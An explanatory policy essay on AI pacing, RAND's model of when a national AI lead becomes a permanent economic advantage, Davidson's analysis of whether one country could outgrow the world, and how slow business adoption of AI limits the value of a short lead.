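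These delays are large compared with the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro lags by 93 days, so a 90-day delay is almost as long as the lag, and a six-week delay is nearly half as long. Amodei thinks the lead over China is longer, though rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). On that estimate, a 90-day delay is a quarter to a half of the lead, and companies would have to wait again after every major model.

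However, a 90-day wait would not cost 90 days of progress. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, and under Anthropic's version they can use the new one for safety and security straight away. The cost in time is

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − pace with the old model ÷ pace with the new model)

If research goes at 1.7 times its historical pace with the old model and 2 times with the new one, a 90-day wait sets research back about 14 days. If the new model would raise the pace from 2 to 10 times, the wait sets it back 72 days. So the rule delays research only a little while AI improves gradually. It would cause the most delay, and be under the greatest pressure, during an intelligence explosion, which Amodei wants it to prevent.

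#### Whether pacing spends the lead

Rhodium Group argues that if fully automated AI research is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if it also slows China down, which supports the strictest controls on chips. In Rhodium's projections, strict enforcement doubles the compute ratio for 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. At 13-fold yearly growth, a doubling is equivalent to a little over three months of growth. Export controls could therefore offset roughly one full 90-day delay, or several of the waits in the gradual case, which each use up less of the lead.

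Amodei accepts the link between the two policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead, and called for maintaining export controls while seeking an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei favours. Astral Codex Ten likewise argues that a lead of one to two years leaves ample room for safety rules.

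The measured lag gives some reason to doubt that confidence. An advantage of one to two years in chips has so far produced a lead of only a few months in models, and safety rules would delay the models. A company that waits alone also risks being overtaken by another American company before any Chinese one, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has moved in the same direction by pausing training of its most capable models in September and proposing shared limits on capability, possibly measured by pretraining loss. But Parekh points out that the proposal has no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement.

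How much pacing would shrink the American lead depends on why Chinese companies are close behind. If they progress mainly by copying American models, a slower leader gives them less to copy, and the lag in months stays about the same. If they progress mainly through their own research, each day of delay shortens the lead by a day. The American official who called distillation the main reason for China's progress therefore has less reason to worry about a speed limit than the people who told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

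## RAND's model of when a lead becomes permanent

A lead of a few months in AI could close, persist, or grow until the follower can no longer catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, models the conditions for each outcome. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it concerns only resources, and a country that has one may be unable or unwilling to dominate others. In about half of the simulated contests, the leader ends up at least a hundred times as rich as the follower, but that share depends heavily on the assumptions Sytsma chose.

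### Four gaps and three equations

The model contains a leading economy and a following one. Each makes a single product using capital, human workers and AI. Four gaps separate them:

- x, technology: how much each unit of labour produces
- z, deployment: how much AI labour each economy has put to work alongside its people
- h, hardware: the chips, data centres and power available to run AI
- k, capital: factories and other ordinary equipment per person

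Each gap is a difference in natural logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. Together they give the gap in income per person:

y = α × k + (1 − α) × (x + z)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

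dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if rivals catch up, positive if better AI helps the leader pull away | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz, λh | How fast the deployment and hardware gaps close by themselves | about −0.37 to −0.09 |
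| β | How much the leader's technology improves through wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | The drag on deployment once it outruns hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The term min(z, h) means that developers learn only from AI that has hardware to run on.

In the model, a lead in capital comes only from a lead in technology. In the fast version, investors immediately build all the capital the better technology can use, so a tenfold lead in productivity produces a tenfold lead in income. In the slow version, the same productivity lead at first produces only a fivefold lead in income, and half of the remaining adjustment takes about ten years. Slow investment delays a widening gap but can't stop it when hardware is plentiful.

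#### What makes a lead grow

With plentiful hardware, the outcome depends on a loop between technology and deployment. Better technology makes AI worth using in more places, and wider use gives developers data for improving it. Imitation works against the loop. The gaps close if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

Suppose each gap would shrink by about 20% a year on its own. Then λx and λz are both −0.2, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the initial lead, so with the same parameters, a 1% lead and a 50% lead will eventually either both grow or both fade.

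When hardware is scarce, the loop has to run through money. Income buys chips, the chips run more AI, and wider use improves the technology, which raises income again. With fast investment, the main condition for the gaps to close becomes

λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

A chip shortage therefore slows the leader but can also protect it, because a poorer follower has less money to overcome the same shortage.

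In the equations, a gap can grow forever, which is unrealistic. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large size.

### How strong self-improvement could be

No historical data exist for a positive λx, so Sytsma builds its upper bound from Forethought's work on automated AI research:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year

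The 1.4 is the current growth rate of software efficiency, which doubles about every six months (ln 2 ÷ 0.5). The 4 is an assumed speed-up from automating research, and subtracting 1 leaves only the additional progress. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after others imitate it. The simulation rounds the result down to 0.5.

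Other plausible inputs give very different results. A threefold speed-up gives 0.14 if a tenth of it survives imitation, and a sixfold speed-up gives 1.75 if half survives. A twofold speed-up, roughly what METR measured at Anthropic, gives about 0.18 under Sytsma's other assumptions, but only if rivals don't speed up too.

The model also uses the number as a different quantity from the one calculated. In the calculation, the log gap widens by 0.53 a year. But in the equation λx multiplies the existing log gap, so a λx of 0.5 widens it by 0.5 a year only when the leader is already 2.7 times ahead, which is a log gap of 1. At a hundredfold lead, the log gap would widen by 2.3 a year, a rate that multiplies the lead by ten in a year. Self-improvement might well accelerate like this, but the calculation isn't evidence that it would do so at that rate.

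A positive λx also requires more than the software feedback condition that growth models use. Even if AI research sped itself up inside the leading country, rivals could copy the results fast enough to keep λx negative.

### Four archetypes

Before the main simulation, Sytsma ran four cases with chosen values, all starting with the same six-month advantage. The last two columns show the long-run yearly growth rate of the log gap, calculated from Sytsma's values for fast investment.

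| Archetype | λx | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | +0.70 | +0.15 |

In the scaling-wall scenario, AI stops improving much, the follower imitates existing AI, and the lead halves every three or four years. The intelligence explosion scenario uses a μ of 0.15, higher than any value in the main simulation, so some of its effect comes from very heavy investment in hardware.

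The development flywheel is the most informative case because the leader pulls further ahead even without self-improving AI. Its AI is only about as productive as a person, and rivals copy it quickly, but the lead still grows because the leader learns a lot from using AI and better AI spreads readily through its economy. A hardware shortage cuts the growth rate of the log gap from 0.70 to 0.15 a year, but the log gap still doubles every four and a half years. Doubling a log gap squares the ratio, so a threefold lead becomes ninefold. Over 20 years, the income gap in this case is comparable to the one in the intelligence explosion.

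The gap stays stable only because chips are scarce. If chips were plentiful and the model's other values stayed the same, the gap would grow almost as fast as the intelligence explosion. If so, a glut of chips could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

Sytsma varied the main values by 20% in either direction, and at least 80 of the 81 variations of each archetype ended the same way. Changes of that size therefore rarely alter the outcome, though this doesn't make any of the archetypes likely.

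### What the simulation found

The main simulation draws the uncertain values at random and follows each contest for 20 years. The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it fades, and investment is either fast or slow. Sytsma's counts imply 500 runs for each of the eight combinations of head start and investment speed, or 4,000 in total.

| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment | Gaps close (fast / slow) |
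|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% / 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% / 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% / 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% / 20% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but barely changes how many leads fade, as the conditions above imply. At the top of the range of head starts, the leader gains about sevenfold over the follower in each area within 24 months.

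A hundredfold gap after 20 years means the leader has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the runs that diverge without reaching that level, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The model classifies both groups of runs as decisive advantages, though incomes in rich countries commonly differ by 30%.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in another 80, and the development flywheel alone drove it in two. Hardware usually becomes scarce before the flywheel can widen the gap that far, and reinvestment then becomes the main driver. Runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others took longer.

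#### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma gave every value within a range the same chance of being drawn. Sytsma's range for λx is 62.5% above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-improving technology. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If the range had stopped at zero, about 5% of all runs would have reached that gap instead of 51%.

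The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma acknowledges that the historical record doesn't show how large either should be, and lets both run from 0 to 1. The product of λx and λz is at most 0.108, when both take their most negative values. About 65% of random pairs of β and ρ have a larger product, so most leads would grow if hardware were plentiful. Far more leads would have faded if values of β and ρ above 0.3 had been excluded as implausible.

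So the simulation can't show how likely a decisive economic advantage is, but it is better evidence of what one would require. In the model, extreme gaps are rare without self-improving technology, even with generous assumptions about learning from use.

### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma then reran the contests that had reached a hundredfold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The follower could try "full-stack denial", which hinders the leader's research and access to hardware, or "ecosystem containment", which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

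| Policy | Strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial works against self-improving technology in about 25% of runs if it starts early, compared with 11.5% if it starts at the fivefold gap. Waiting lowers the success rate this much because a large gap widens quickly. If the log gap grows exponentially at a rate of 0.3 a year, a 10% lead takes more than nine years to become fivefold and only three and a half more to become hundredfold, so a government that waited for an obvious gap would have used up most of its time.

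Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. That holds for self-improving technology but is less convincing for technology that doesn't improve itself. In that case, strong denial worked almost equally well at a range of early starting points. Tripling the strength of denial at the fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. These figures come from only about 80 runs.

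The policies fail against self-improving technology partly because they have so little effect on it in the model. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the simulation draws values of up to 0.5, so the policy turns only about one in eight positive values negative. Determining whether a real blockade of chips would have a larger effect requires evidence from outside the model.

In the simulated policies, a follower restrains the leader, whereas today the United States is the leader and is using export controls to slow China. In the model's terms, the American controls would widen the hardware gap, and Sytsma didn't test that.

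### If AI does not fully replace human labour

The model assumes that AI can do every job a person can, including physical ones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI less strictly, as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The difference could matter a great deal if the jobs AI can't do are essential.

In an appendix, Sytsma replaces the assumption with a formula in which σ measures how easily AI can substitute for people. The effect of 1% more AI on total effective labour is then

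s = (ηa)^ε ÷ (1 + (ηa)^ε), with ε = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where a is the amount of AI labour per person and η is its productivity compared with a human worker's. The table works this out for three values of σ.

| AI labour relative to human labour (ηa) | Perfect substitute | Good substitute (σ = 2) | Poor substitute (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 9 times | 0.90% | 0.75% | 0.10% |
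| 99 times | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.01% |

Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage, because the effect approaches 1% as AI becomes abundant, but this holds only when σ is above 1. If AI and people are poor substitutes, each addition of AI labour achieves less than the last because human work is the bottleneck. The leader could then deploy a hundred times as much AI as the follower and get little extra income, although better technology could still raise its output.

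Estimates of AI's economic effects also vary with how much human work AI is assumed to replace. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, collects studies in which AI replaces only some human work. They mostly predict that AI will raise GDP by a total of 1% to 45% over about ten years. Even if the leader got the full 45% and the follower got nothing, the leader would gain less than a 1.5-fold lead. The report contrasts these studies with a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. If the leader grew that fast and the follower grew by 3% a year, a hundredfold gap would open in under 14 years.

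The extreme results therefore nearly require full replacement. Sytsma's earlier *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) had separate scenarios for AI as an assistive tool and AI as an autonomous worker, and the later model covers only a world like the second.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson reaches a similar possibility by a simpler route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may keep accelerating. Davidson's illustration uses the formula

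Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − c × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, c is a constant and t is time. A larger economy accelerates sooner. Take a leader that starts twice as large as its rival. By the time the leader's economy has doubled, it is three times as large as the rival's. When it has grown a hundredfold, it is 101 times as large, and the rival hasn't yet doubled. The leader could gain this position without attacking anyone. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

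#### Trade

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone, but countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade with itself and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to leave the others behind. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Davidson also thinks the United States could reach that share alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

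Cutting off the rest of the world would hurt the leader's own economy, because no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the US would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that the leader could withdraw from trade gradually, and that losing a few weeks of growth would matter little if the economy were doubling every year or faster. That reply assumes very fast growth, but the cause of such growth is in dispute, and a leader that still depended on foreign machines might never reach it.

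Sytsma's model leaves out trade in goods and services, so it can't show whether a follower would fall behind or share in the leader's growth by supplying things the leader needs.

#### Imitation

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can buy the products, take them apart and copy them. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and if several AI companies competed for the business, the German firm could keep most of the profit. To stop such sales, a government would have to restrict its own companies.

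Followers could copy the leader quickly if their AI were nearly as capable. But if an intelligence explosion turned their usual lag into a wide gap, their copies would be obsolete before they were finished.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted political effort to block imitation. In the most likely version, America and its allies would jointly extend their chip controls against authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power might also try to block imitation.

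A leader could also make a temporary advantage last by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used its lead to occupy the rest of the solar system could stay ahead after others copied its technology. But a country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of those resources, which would preserve its lead without widening it.

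A single company would have a harder task. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Davidson estimates that just after AGI, capital would double closer to once a year. In a later note, Davidson calls the scenario more plausible if the doubling starts after a software intelligence explosion, but still unlikely.

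### Slow adoption as a brake

A lead in AI models raises a country's income only if people there use the models, and so far adoption has been slow. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from Census Bureau data, that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. A firm counts as a user if it used AI for any business function in the past two weeks, so much of this use may be trivial.

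The effects on business are smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, though 69% of the firms used it. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites the Census survey, in which 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their number of employees.

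Slow adoption makes a short lead worth less. The Census figure has risen about seven percentage points in a year, from about 18% in November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question. At that rate, only about 2% of American workplaces would start using AI during a four-month lead, before followers had equally good models. Earlier technologies were also slow to raise productivity. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, a delay about as long as the whole period Sytsma simulates.

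But today's adoption may be a poor guide to AI that can fully replace a worker, because such AI might fit into an existing job, whereas firms have to reorganise their work around an assistant. Large firms are also adopting AI faster. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Sytsma based the speed of deployment partly on smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10% to 50% of Americans. If use grew by seven percentage points a year, AI would reach half of American workplaces in mid-2030, which isn't much slower than smartphones spread.

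AI companies can also use their own models without waiting for other firms to adopt them, which is why research at Anthropic could speed up while most firms noticed nothing. Slow adoption therefore slows the accumulation of income more than it slows self-improving technology, and self-improvement accounts for nearly all of the extreme gaps in the simulation.

Investors are also funding hardware ahead of adoption. Lichtenberg puts global spending on AI infrastructure and related investment at more than $1 trillion in 2026. But in Sytsma's reinvestment loop, income from using AI pays for more chips, and most firms report no such income yet. If the returns don't arrive, spending could fall before the loop starts.

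A country also has to turn AI into power at an acceptable cost. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because AGI would have to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The paper also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A follower would therefore probably not wait for ordinary imitation to work.

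A follower might even put slightly worse models to use sooner than the leader uses its best ones, and the country with the better AI could then gain less income. Sytsma's simulation leaves out this possibility because the follower never starts with any advantage.
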